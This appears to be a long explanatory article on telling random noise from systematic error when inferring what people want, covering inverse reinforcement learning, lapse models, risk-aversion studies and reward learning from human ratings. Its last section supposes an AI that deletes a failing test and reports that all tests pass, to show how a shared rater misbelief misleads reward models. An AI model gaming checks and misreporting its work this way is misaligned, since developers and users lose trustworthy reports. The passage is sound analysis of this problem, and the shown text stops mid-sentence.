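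Some lapses may be exploration rather than random error, as *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* concludes. The paper distinguishes true lapses from other errors on easy trials, which can come from low sensitivity or changing habits. A lapse parameter can keep lapses from distorting the other estimates even if the model misspecifies their cause.

### Noise that affects only a few actions

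Using a single noise level means treating all of an actor's choices as equally reliable. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, assume that most actions are close to optimal and a few are badly wrong. They give each recorded action its own reliability α, between 0 and 1, so that its probability is proportional to exp(α × Q(s, a)). An action with α = 0 is equally probable under every reward function, so it does not affect the reward estimate.

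The prior has to favour values of α near 1 without making very low ones too improbable. Zheng and colleagues write α as exp(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. With the rate they chose, an action has a 10% chance of a reliability below 0.1. A normal distribution with the same height at zero would make this chance only 0.4%, so a bad action would keep more of its influence. (In the fit, they also halved the weight of the prior, which makes low reliabilities easier still.)

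The method alternates between estimating how reliable each action is, given the current reward function, and re-estimating the reward function, giving less weight to unreliable actions.

In the first test, simulated agents crossed grids with random costs. The noise was of the kind the model assumes, with an average reliability of 0.9 for nine in ten routes and 0.1 for the rest. The method recovered the costs and identified the unreliable routes more accurately than either a version with a normal prior or Ramachandran and Amir's method, which treats all actions as equally reliable.

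The second test used over 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. Zheng and colleagues wanted to know what routes drivers prefer when they carry passengers, but deliberately included some trips, about 10% of the total, in which the taxi was empty or obviously taking a detour. Their method was better than the other two at predicting new passenger trips and at identifying the empty taxis. But a driver looking for passengers isn't making random errors. The model classified these trips as noise because they were rare and didn't fit the majority's goal.

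A sparse-noise prior can therefore fail when the systematic error is common. The colour-blind sorter puts 19 of every 20 red objects in the green bin. An observer who had to infer the right bin would most easily treat those 19 as reliable and the other as the outlier. Similarly, if thirteen cooks always take salt and the one good cook nearly always takes sugar, the method would tend to dismiss the good cook.

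### Learning a prior from other people

An observer with records of many people can estimate how much noise to expect. In a *hierarchical* model, each person has their own noise level, drawn from a distribution that describes the group, and the observer infers both. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf used structured priors of this kind for several experts doing the same task, or one expert doing several tasks. Choi and Kim (2015), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a framework that includes most earlier methods as special cases and models how far experts fall short of optimal behaviour.

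Suppose we estimate from other workers' records that rates of unintended actions follow a Beta(2, 18) distribution, which has a mean of 10%. A new worker makes 4 unintended actions in 10. The estimate for this worker is (2 + 4)/(20 + 10), or 20%, which is a third of the way from the group's average of 10% to the worker's own 40%. If the worker had instead made 40 unintended actions in 100, the estimate would be 35%. The longer a worker's record, the less the group's average affects the estimate.

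The observer can learn how common the blind spot is in the same way. If one worker in ten turns out to be colour-blind, even the observer who expected a lot of noise, with the Beta(8, 12) prior, would reach 85% instead of 35% after the ten trials.

Errors shared by the whole group can end up in a hierarchical noise prior. If all the earlier workers were colour-blind too, and the observer counted their mistakes with red objects as slips, their error rates would be around 26%. A prior with this mean and the same strength as the others, Beta(5.2, 14.8), lowers the probability of a blind spot after the ten trials to 60%. Such a prior also assumes that the new worker resembles the earlier ones, which the observer has to judge from other information.

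Hierarchical models are now a standard option for fitting lapses. *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function*, from the Palamedes documentation, describes a model that estimates the lapse rate alongside the other parameters and can report averages across people. Fitting a separate lapse rate for each participant sometimes makes little difference. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements* reports that refitting its data this way shifted the estimates of precision slightly but did not change the differences between conditions.

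### Any reward function can fit any behaviour

So far, the observer has considered only a few kinds of error. To avoid this restriction, the observer might try to learn everything about how a person plans, along with what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine both.

They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer would reveal nothing new.

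For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that maps the reward function to π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. If a cook takes the salt, the observer can suppose that the cook loves salt, hates it or wants something unrelated to it, and then choose a planner that turns that preference into taking the salt.

Watching the actor in more environments may reduce ordinary ambiguity about rewards. It does not necessarily reduce the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the actor's planner, because the unknown planner can produce any behaviour in those environments too.

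It also limits how well an assistant can do. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the assistant has to bring either sugar or salt, and each is worth between −1 and 1. If it always brings sugar, it may do 2 units worse than if it had brought salt. If it tosses a coin, its average loss is at most 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

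### Why a simplicity prior may not help

A planner that ignores its input seems contrived, so the observer might prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R), known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless as accounts of what the person wants:

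- The person wants nothing. The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner produces π regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

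All three degenerate pairs are simple relative to the behaviour itself. Given the shortest program for any compatible pair, we can apply its planner to its reward function to get π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. If the extra instructions take at most c bits, the shortest program for a degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than that of the simplest compatible pair.

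A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that responds to each reward as p would respond to its negative. Turning one pair into the other takes only a few instructions, so the two pairs have similar complexity.

These results don't yet show that a simplicity prior fails. The usual version halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit needed to describe it. If the sensible explanation were the simplest, and a degenerate one took 20 more bits, the degenerate one would be about a million times less probable. The same calculation applies to the reversed reward function. But the sensible explanation could also be the longer one, since the difference in length depends on the programming language.

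The argument therefore needs a further claim, that a sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture and give three reasons for it:

- A sensible pair has to specify every bias precisely. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, an effect called anchoring, and the pair has to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.
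- The behaviour doesn't settle which actions are mistakes. People from different cultures explain the same actions differently, and one person's judgement of what is rational can change after hearing an argument.
- Many people have looked for a simple rule that derives preferences from behaviour, and nobody has found one.

The second reason seems the strongest, because a program that only has to reproduce the behaviour can leave out the information about which actions are mistakes. But none of the reasons is a proof, and the conjecture is hard to test because the observer can't calculate Kolmogorov complexity in practice.

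Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs remain simple even if the measure includes running time. Requiring only the reward function to be simple still allows the person who wants nothing, and requiring only the planner to be simple allows the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that uses one pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

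### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes an observer who allows every possible planner, so it doesn't apply to one who considers only a few named biases. Evans and colleagues' model, for instance, includes no walker who wants nothing or always does the worst thing available. Its posterior can therefore favour one preference over another, although the result still depends on the prior probability of high noise.

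Even softmax choice contains a restriction of this kind. The probability of an action depends on β × Q, so an actor with β = 2 who likes sugar behaves exactly like an actor with β = −2 who hates it just as strongly. Observers exclude the second actor by requiring β to be at least zero. Without this assumption, which is natural enough to overlook, they could not tell from the actor's choices whether the actor likes or hates sugar.

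Restricting the planner isn't always enough. In Skalse and Abate's example of the gym, the observer needed restrictions on rewards as well.

A restriction can also be wrong. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, imagine a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The natural explanation is that the student underestimated the work. But an observer whose model includes hyperbolic discounting as the only bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

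Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as a reason to look for minimal assumptions rather than to give up. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

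They suggest that some of the missing information might come from inside the person. For example, a poker player who calls with a strong hand may want to win the money, or she may want her opponent to win because she is trying to charm him. These two reward functions are exact opposites. If she is working out the odds from her cards, she probably expects to win and wants the money, but if she is judging from her opponent's confident manner, she probably expects to lose and wants him to win. An observer can use this evidence only if they know which of her mental processes represents the cards and which represents the opponent, and this again requires assumptions.

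### Learning how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tested whether a few general assumptions could replace a list of specific biases. They represented the planner by a *value iteration network*, a neural network structured like a standard planning algorithm. The network takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Because it is differentiable, the observer can adjust either the planner or the reward function to fit the behaviour.

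They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who always minimises the negative of their reward function also plans consistently. They therefore tried two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the reward function in some tasks. The network learns how the person plans from 7,000 such tasks, and the observer then keeps it fixed while inferring the rewards in 1,000 others.
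- The person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate an optimal planner in simulated tasks. The observer uses it to make a first estimate of the rewards, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

The simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. One planned optimally, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or hyperbolic discounters of the naive or sophisticated type. Each of the six came in a version with softmax noise and a version without. The score is the reward that a perfect planner earns by following the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the averages from the results that Shah and colleagues give for each simulated person:

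| Observer's model | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that expects optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that expects softmax noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network trained on known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that starts near optimal and adapts | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that expects optimal behaviour | 95.8% | 48.1% | 72.0% |

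Both learning methods did better overall than either fixed assumption about noise, but mostly because they could adapt to people with and without noise. For people without noise, they did no better than the network that assumed optimal behaviour. Learning the biases helped most clearly with noisy hyperbolic discounters. The network trained on known rewards scored almost 99% for both types of discounter, compared with 77% and 75% for the network that assumed softmax noise. But it did slightly worse than the softmax network for noisy people who were overconfident.

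Shah and colleagues conclude that the harm from the neural network's imperfect planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. When the person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored 86.9% and 88.5%. The exact planner also did better for every biased person who acted without noise, although its model contained no biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who still reaches the best square shows the observer where that square is, which is enough for a high score.

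The exact planner's scores fell sharply for some of the noisy people, to under 9% for one who was otherwise optimal. Shah and colleagues did not test an exact planner that allowed for noise, so the comparison doesn't show how much of learning's advantage would remain over a good conventional model. They recommend a middle ground between flexible learning and building in known human biases. All of their people were simulated, and few observers will know what a real person wants in 7,000 tasks.

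Assuming that people are close to optimal also biases the observer towards explaining behaviour by preferences rather than mistakes. Suppose a cook takes salt every time. The cook may like salt, or may want sugar and have the two jars mixed up. If the observer considers the two tastes equally likely but gives a mix-up a probability of only 1 in 100, the posterior probability that the cook likes salt is 99%, and seeing the cook take salt again won't change it. Kim and colleagues' 2026 method has a similar limitation, since it relies on upper limits for how much reward each demonstrator loses. Wei and colleagues make a similar assumption about beliefs, namely that the actor's internal model is accurate.

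Without any such assumption, so that the network didn't start as an optimal planner, adjusting the planner and the rewards together gave an average score of only 2.6%. Yet this version predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 69% of the simulated people's actions, compared with 61% for the version that started near optimal, and it did better for all twelve people. Choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have favoured the version whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

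## Data and checks that separate noise from systematic error

An observer who can't decide between two explanations needs to see the actor in situations where they predict different behaviour. Often a small change is enough. Suppose a shelf holds white sugar, brown sugar, salt and baking soda, and a cook sometimes takes the wrong jar when the recipe calls for white sugar. Four explanations make these predictions:

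| Change | Slips | Softmax noise | Cook confuses salt and sugar | Cook likes salt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the dish | Errors spread over all the wrong jars | Mostly the cheapest error, brown sugar | Mostly salt | Mostly salt |
| Make mistakes more costly | No change | Fewer errors | No change | Less salt, if the cost outweighs the taste |
| Label the jars | No change | No change | Salt errors stop | No change |
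| Let the cook taste each dish | No change | No change | Salt errors may stop | No change |

No single row separates all four explanations, but repeating the dish and labelling the jars would do so together.

### Repeating the same situation

Repeating the choice shows whether the errors vary or stay the same. Under the slip model, the three wrong jars are equally likely, so the chance that five mistakes all involve the same jar is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81.

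Real slips may be less evenly spread across the jars. If the salt stands next to the sugar, a hurried cook will grab it by mistake more often than a jar at the far end. Swapping the salt with the baking soda would test whether the cook takes salt by mistake or by preference. A cook who misses the sugar by a few centimetres will now take baking soda, while one who likes salt will still take the salt.

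*Bias* is a consistent error in one direction, whereas *variability* is how much a person's answers differ when the same problem is repeated. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* points out that variability can come from overreacting to particular observations as well as from noise.

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, give the example of a politician whose true approval rating is 60% every week. One company polls 900 people and another polls 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9, but the politician assumes the samples are the same size and takes a simple average. The simple average has a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the best estimate, so its variance is almost three times as large, even though the politician makes no arithmetic mistakes. Someone who saw only the politician's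 estimates would probably attribute the extra variation to carelessness.

Showing people the same thing twice doesn't always remove this kind of variation, because the senses add a little noise that a bad method can amplify. Beck and colleagues simulated two detectors that judge which way a striped pattern tilts, one ideal for the task and the other designed for stripes half as wide. With the same pattern and the same small amount of noise in the image, the second detector's responses had a standard deviation 54 times as large as the first's.

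The observer therefore has to reproduce what the actor knows as well as the external situation. If the politician sees the same two polling figures again and gives the same wrong estimate, the error is systematic.

In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) tested where such variability arises. People saw 2 to 16 tilted patterns, one after another, then judged which of two or three categories the patterns came from. Each category had its own typical tilt. Noise in the final choice would have the same effect however many patterns there were, whereas noise in seeing or interpreting each pattern would add up. Variability rose steadily with the number of patterns, so it couldn't come from the final choice alone.

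Poor eyesight was not a good explanation either. It would mean people could not distinguish tilts less than about 19 degrees apart with two categories, and 23 degrees with three, even though the patterns were the same. In a second experiment, some trials asked only about the tilt of the last pattern, and on those trials the threshold for telling tilts apart was 2.4 degrees.

The remaining source was the way people interpreted and combined the patterns, as Beck and colleagues had suggested for complex tasks. But Drugowitsch and colleagues attributed about two thirds of this part to noise in people's mental calculations and only a third to consistent departures from the best method.

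### Changing the stakes or the information

Changing the cost of a mistake can separate softmax noise from slips. A cook with β = 2, choosing between two jars, makes these errors:

| Reward lost by a mistake | Softmax choice, β = 2 | Slip model, η = 0.238 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 11.9% |

When a mistake lowers the reward by 1, we can't tell the two cooks apart. When it lowers the reward by 2, we should expect about one mistake in 50 choices from the first cook and about six from the second.

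If people can decide how hard to concentrate, a fall in errors as the stakes rise is weaker evidence for softmax choice. A cook who normally grabs ingredients without looking may check carefully when the cake is for a wedding, and so make fewer mistakes.

Higher stakes can also show whether confused people know they are confused. A cook who isn't sure which jar holds the sugar may taste the contents before making a wedding cake, whereas one who is wrongly certain has no reason to.

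The most direct test for a blind spot is to reveal the hidden feature. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' mock kitchen, if the missing labels caused all the mistakes with salt and sugar, labelling those two ingredients should lower the error rate from about 24% to 17%. Labels might also make people more careful in general, so a good experiment would include a comparison group that sees labels on two unrelated jars instead.

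A task with a known reward, like those Ghosal and colleagues used to fit β, measures noise separately if the systematic error cannot occur in it. Drugowitsch and colleagues followed the same principle in their trials with only the last pattern, which tested people's eyesight without requiring them to combine patterns.

### Watching errors over time

A constant slip rate produces about as many errors at the end of a record as at the beginning, whereas a false belief may disappear once its consequences become obvious. Suppose a cook makes 20 mistakes in 100 dishes, 16 of them in the first 50. This record is over 100 times as probable under a model with a separate error rate for each half as under a model with a single rate. The single rate of 20% is also a poor forecast of the cook's future mistakes, because the rate over the last 50 dishes was only 8%.

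Practice can reduce clumsiness too, so the observer should check which errors decline. If the cook stops confusing salt and sugar after one ruined cake but makes other mistakes as often as before, the cook has probably learned which jar is which.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, analyses what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like, such as a person trying different kinds of film. The learner sees the rewards of their actions, but the observer sees only the actions. The results depend on what the observer can assume about how the learner learns.

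The weaker assumption is that the learner's average loss per step, compared with the best behaviour, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then identify good actions by treating the learner's latest action as the best one. If the situation is always the same and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss of an observer who follows this rule is at most 1 more than the upper bound on the learner's total loss.

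But the observer can't find out how good the actions a person never takes are. Someone who takes sugar from the start and never tries anything else may value salt just as much or not at all, and loses nothing by choosing sugar in either case.

The stronger assumption is that the learner follows softmax choice with a β the observer knows, and that its reward estimates approach the true values. The observer can then count how often each action occurs and work out which rewards would produce those frequencies. Early mistakes distort the estimate, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. If the learner's average error after t steps is proportional to 1/√t, the observer's average error falls almost as fast. The estimate is less reliable when some actions are rare.

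These results are theoretical and don't give an observer a way to estimate β while the actor is learning. They also don't apply to a cook who never discovers that a belief is false, because that cook's estimates don't approach the truth and the later part of the record is as misleading as the beginning.

### Choice lists that make noise visible

An observer can also design two tasks in which noise has opposite effects. Economists often find that people with lower cognitive ability are more risk averse, meaning they give up more money on average to avoid risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) suspected that these people were just choosing more randomly, and used two such tasks to test the finding in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*.

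Each task was a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In the first row of one list, the safer lottery paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns with equal probability, and the riskier one paid 5 or 60. The safer lottery stayed the same throughout the list, while the top prize of the riskier one rose to 220 crowns. The number of times a person chose the safer lottery measured their risk aversion.

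Someone who chooses completely at random makes five safe choices on average. If a person would make n safe choices without errors, but chooses at random with probability e on each row, the expected number is

n + e × (5 − n)

Noise therefore pulls the number of safe choices towards five. Someone who only cares about the average payout should make two safe choices in the first list and five in the second. Suppose a slightly risk-averse person would make three and seven. If this person chooses at random 20% of the time, the expected numbers become 3.4 and 6.6, so the person seems more risk averse than they really are when judged by the first list, and less when judged by the second.

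In a 2013 working paper, Andersson and colleagues report an online experiment, played for real money, to which Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of adults. Of the 2,334 people who completed the experiment with the first list in 2008, 1,396 completed the second about a year later. The researchers measured cognitive ability as the number of pattern puzzles, out of 20, that a person solved in ten minutes. They excluded people who chose the same side in every row.

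Higher ability went with fewer safe choices among the remaining 1,756 people in the first experiment (a correlation of −0.073), but with more among the 1,142 in the second (0.114). The signs also differed for the 905 people in both groups (−0.120 and 0.084). If ability were linked to risk preferences, the correlation should have had the same sign in both experiments.

The correlations are small. Ability explains about 0.5% of the variation in safe choices in the first list and 1.3% in the second. Ability could also be weakly linked with risk preferences alongside the noise, since such a link would strengthen one correlation and weaken the other without necessarily changing either sign.

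The lists also can't show whether the "noise" was random. Someone who finds the choices difficult might switch to the riskier lottery around the middle of any list, which would also pull the number of safe choices towards five. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments fit both explanations.

Their results hardly changed when they kept only people who switched exactly once. Independent errors on each row would often make people switch back and forth. For those who switched once, the error must have affected where they switched, which could mean a random switching point or a preference for the middle.

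### Why the noise model also needs the right data

A more flexible statistical model can allow people with different abilities to have different amounts of noise. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Inference in Risk Elicitation Tasks*, tested whether this is enough, using the same experiments. They estimated how much each extra puzzle solved changes a standard coefficient of risk aversion:

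| Data | Same noise for everyone | Noise varies between people |
|---|---|---|
| First list | −0.0148 | −0.0130 |
| Second list | 0.0011 | 0.0016 |
| Both lists | −0.0088 | −0.0065 |

With only the first list, allowing noise to vary made little difference, and the apparent link remained highly significant. Combining the lists without allowing noise to vary reduced the link but left it marginally significant. The link stopped being significant only when the researchers combined the lists and also allowed noise to vary. In that analysis, people who solved more puzzles also made fewer random choices.

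The final estimate is compatible with no link but doesn't rule one out. Its 95% interval, from about −0.015 to 0.002, still just includes the estimate from the first list alone. The reversal between the two lists is stronger evidence that noise was distorting the results.

Later evidence supports this interpretation. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (2019), a review, found a small negative correlation between the two when people chose between possible gains. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 results from 30 studies and accounted for how each task would classify someone who chose at random. It found no credible link between ability and risk aversion.

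The same check is useful for any test of preferences. Suppose a test has ten choices, and the riskier option pays more on average in seven of them. A risk-neutral person makes three safe choices, but someone who chooses by tossing a coin makes five on average, and so seems risk averse. An observer can calculate this before collecting any data.

Even noise that favours neither option can look like a systematic preference. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* shows that symmetric noise in both preferences and responses can make people who are risk neutral on average look risk averse or risk seeking. But noise doesn't explain every anomaly. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair only divides both probabilities by four, so expected utility theory doesn't allow this reversal, known as the *common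 ratio effect*. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tested the effect with a method that assumes no particular form of noise, and found a systematic preference that noise could not explain.

### Comparing people who share a goal

When several people want the same thing, the differences between them can help separate noise from bias. IRLEED, the method in Beliaev and Pedarsani's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2025), assumes that everyone shares a true reward r, but that each person i acts on r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is the person's *reward bias*. Each person makes softmax choices under this reward with inverse temperature βᵢ, called the person's *precision*.

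A person's choices reveal only the product βᵢ(r + εᵢ). Suppose three shoppers choose cereals by price and sugar content, and we know this product for each of them. Here are two explanations that fit their choices perfectly:

| Shopper | Product for price and sugar | If the true weights are 1 and 1 | If the true weights are 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 and 2 | β = 2, no bias | β = 2, bias of −0.5 and 0.5 |
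| Second | 1 and 1 | β = 1, no bias | β = 1, bias of −0.5 and 0.5 |
| Third | 3 and 1 | β = 2, bias of 0.5 and −0.5 | β = 2, no bias |

Lower precision can explain the difference between the first two shoppers, but not the third shopper's different ratio. At least one shopper must be biased, but the choices don't show which one.

Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the solutions that fit best, but others fit equally well. The shared reward could even be zero, with everything each person does counted as bias. They therefore penalize the squared size of the biases. In the example, the penalty is 0.5 for the first explanation, which has a single biased shopper, and 1 for the second, so the method would select the first.

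This works if biases are small and differ between people. If the first two shoppers both exaggerate the importance of sugar, the penalty favours the wrong explanation. The penalty also doesn't determine the scale of the rewards, because halving the true reward and all the biases while doubling every β leaves behaviour unchanged and reduces the penalty by three quarters. The observer has to set the scale in some other way, or the result will depend on where the algorithm starts and when it stops.

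To fit the model, the algorithm compares what each person did with what the current estimates predict. It uses these differences to adjust that person's bias, and sums everyone's differences to adjust the shared reward, giving more weight to people with a higher β. It raises a person's β if they earn more than predicted, measured by the reward they seem to be acting on, and lowers it if they earn less.

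In a simulated grid with five demonstrators, IRLEED performed 30.3% better on average than a standard method that treats all demonstrations as coming from one person. The improvement was largest when the demonstrators were biased but precise. Their biases were independent and averaged zero, which matched IRLEED's assumptions.

Beliaev and Pedarsani also simulated three demonstrators in Lunar Lander who were both noisy and biased. When the algorithms learned only from recorded games, the IRLEED policy scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator. The underlying algorithm, which models neither precision nor bias, scored 0.81 times as much, and an earlier method that estimated only precision scored 0.84, so modelling the bias made a large difference. When the demonstrators were precise and unbiased, all three algorithms scored about the same as the best demonstrator.

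The test with human data is harder to interpret. It combined games by a simulated expert with games by skilled human players in Space Invaders and Q*bert, and IRLEED scored 17% higher than the underlying algorithm. But the human recordings had different colours and timing, and the human players had scored higher than the simulated expert, so the method was probably correcting more for differences in the recordings than for bad play.

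Outside the grid, Beliaev and Pedarsani measured how well the learned policies performed but did not examine the inferred rewards. They also give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard methods. Their results are good evidence that the extra parameters help with imitation, but weaker evidence that IRLEED correctly distinguishes careless people from biased ones.

### Treating high noise as a warning

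A high noise estimate can be a sign of an incomplete model, so a robot can treat it as a reason for caution. Fisac and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to a robot that has to avoid people. The robot predicts where a person will walk and continually updates its estimate of β. If the person keeps doing things the model can't explain, this estimate falls and the predictions spread out.

Suppose a robot expects someone to walk straight to a door. At each step, the person can go forwards or turn left or right, and turning loses 1 unit of reward. The robot considers β = 5 and β = 0.2 equally likely, so it predicts a 68% chance of a step forwards. Then the person steps left, which is about 47 times as probable at β = 0.2 as at β = 5. The robot now gives β = 0.2 a probability of 98%. It predicts only a 39% chance that the next step will be forwards, so it leaves more space on both sides.

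Fisac and colleagues demonstrated their approach with a small drone flying around a walking person. When the robot's model of the person fails, the person may be avoiding a puddle that the robot can't detect, or may just be wandering about. It is safer to stop relying on the prediction in both cases, so the robot doesn't need to identify the cause.

The same idea can keep a robot from inferring a preference the person doesn't have. Suppose a person pushes a robot arm away from a laptop, and the push also raises the cup it is carrying. If the robot's model includes the height of the cup but not the distance to the laptop, the robot may infer that the person wants the cup higher. The 2018 method for learning from corrections by Bobu and colleagues, described earlier, detects that the push was an inefficient way to raise the cup and changes the robot's objective less. This reduced unintended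 learning in a study with people and a real robot arm. Bobu and colleagues extended the approach to full demonstrations in 2020.

But the robot also ignores what the person wanted. It avoids the false conclusion about the cup but still carries the cup over the laptop, so the person has to push again. Ten similar pushes would be good evidence of a missing preference, yet a robot that only lowers β will treat each one as a reason to learn less. Similarly, a robot that keeps its distance from a person avoiding a puddle will never learn to predict the detour.

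A low β is therefore most useful as a temporary safeguard. If the unexplained behaviour recurs, the observer should look for a missing feature or ask the person, as Merker and colleagues' robot does.

### Checking a fitted model

The simplest check is whether errors cluster. The colour-blind sorter made mistakes on all 20 red objects and 6 of the 80 green ones. If colour made no difference, the chance that 26 mistakes would include every red object would be about 4 in 10¹⁶. The observer can make the same comparison for time of day, position on the belt or any other recorded feature.

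An observer can also check whether previous events affect people's choices. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that people leaned slightly towards the category that had been correct in the previous trial, although the order was random. An observer who looked only at the patterns in the current trial would count this tendency as noise.

An observer who checks 40 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level should expect two false alarms, and so needs to confirm any cluster with new data. The check also can't find clusters that depend on something the observer didn't record.

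An estimate at the edge of its permitted range, like GEM's slip rate of 40%, is another warning sign. The first step is to widen the range, though sometimes the estimate will then move to the new edge. For example, suppose a cook chooses correctly between two jars ten times, and each mistake would lose 1 unit. The likelihood keeps rising with β, so the best estimate is whatever maximum the observer sets. The ten choices are evidence only against low values of β, since their probability is 4% at β = 1 and 28% at β = 2, and it approaches 100% as β increases.

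The observer should also refit the model at several noise levels. For the sorter, the 19 red objects in the green bin give 114 nats of evidence for colour-blindness at a slip rate of 1%, 69 at 10% and 37 at 40%, so the conclusion is the same at all three rates. But if only two mistakes suggest a blind spot, the conclusion can change with the assumed noise level, and the observer needs more data.

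The 2018 analysis by Andersson and colleagues shows the same contrast in real data. Allowing noise to vary between people reduced the link between cognitive ability and risk aversion by about a quarter. It barely changed the links with two personality traits, agreeableness and openness, so the personality findings depend much less on the noise model.

Finally, the observer can test the whole procedure on artificial data. Drugowitsch and colleagues generated choices from each of their three models, with noise in perception, inference or the final choice, and confirmed that their comparison could identify the source. To test for blind spots, the observer could simulate one careless worker and one colour-blind worker, with as many trials as the real record. If the procedure can't distinguish them, its conclusion about the real worker will depend mainly on the prior.

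## Noise and missing information in human ratings of AI outputs

AI developers often ask people which of two outputs they prefer, and fit a *reward model* that predicts the answers. They then train the AI to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Like inverse reinforcement learning, this process, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, infers what people want from their choices, so an observer can confuse noise in the ratings with other causes.

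The usual formula is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(a) is the score of output a, then

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

This is softmax choice between two options with β left out, so the noise level affects the scale of the scores, and the fitted differences are β times the true ones. The ranking doesn't depend on β, but the scale matters because developers usually balance the learned reward against a penalty for moving away from the original AI model. If one group of raters has β = 2 and another has β = 0.5, the same penalty counts four times as much against the reward learned from the second group as against the reward learned from the first.

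Raters often disagree. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, cite three earlier projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23 to 37% of the time, although the reward models assumed a single rater.

### Three causes of 70% agreement

Suppose an AI makes two attempts to repair a program. Attempt A comes with a short note saying that all the tests pass. Attempt B comes with a longer note that explains each change and lists one test that still fails. Raters see only the notes, and prefer A in 70% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a score 0.85 higher than B, but the 70% could have several causes:

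- *Carelessness.* A really does pass the tests, and every rater who reads both notes prefers it. But raters read them in only two comparisons out of five, and otherwise pick at random. They therefore choose A 40% + 30% = 70% of the time. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) models unreliable raters in this way.
- *Different values.* A passes the tests. Seven raters in ten want a working program and always choose A. The other three want to understand the changes and always choose B.
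- *A shared false belief.* A passes only because the AI deleted the failing test. Compared with B, raters value a genuine repair at 2 units more and a faked one at 2 units less. They can't see the deletion, and think A is 71% likely to be genuine. Its expected advantage is 0.71 × 2 − 0.29 × 2 = 0.84, so raters with β = 1 choose it 70% of the time.

If the raters are careless, the developer should train the AI to produce A, and can confirm this by collecting more ratings. If the raters have different values, no single ranking suits everyone, so the AI should adapt to each user or ask what they want.

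If the raters share a false belief, the AI should produce B, and more ratings of the notes would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. More reliable raters wouldn't help either, because with β = 10 nearly everyone would choose A, and the developer would see little disagreement to suggest a problem.

Two further checks would separate the causes:

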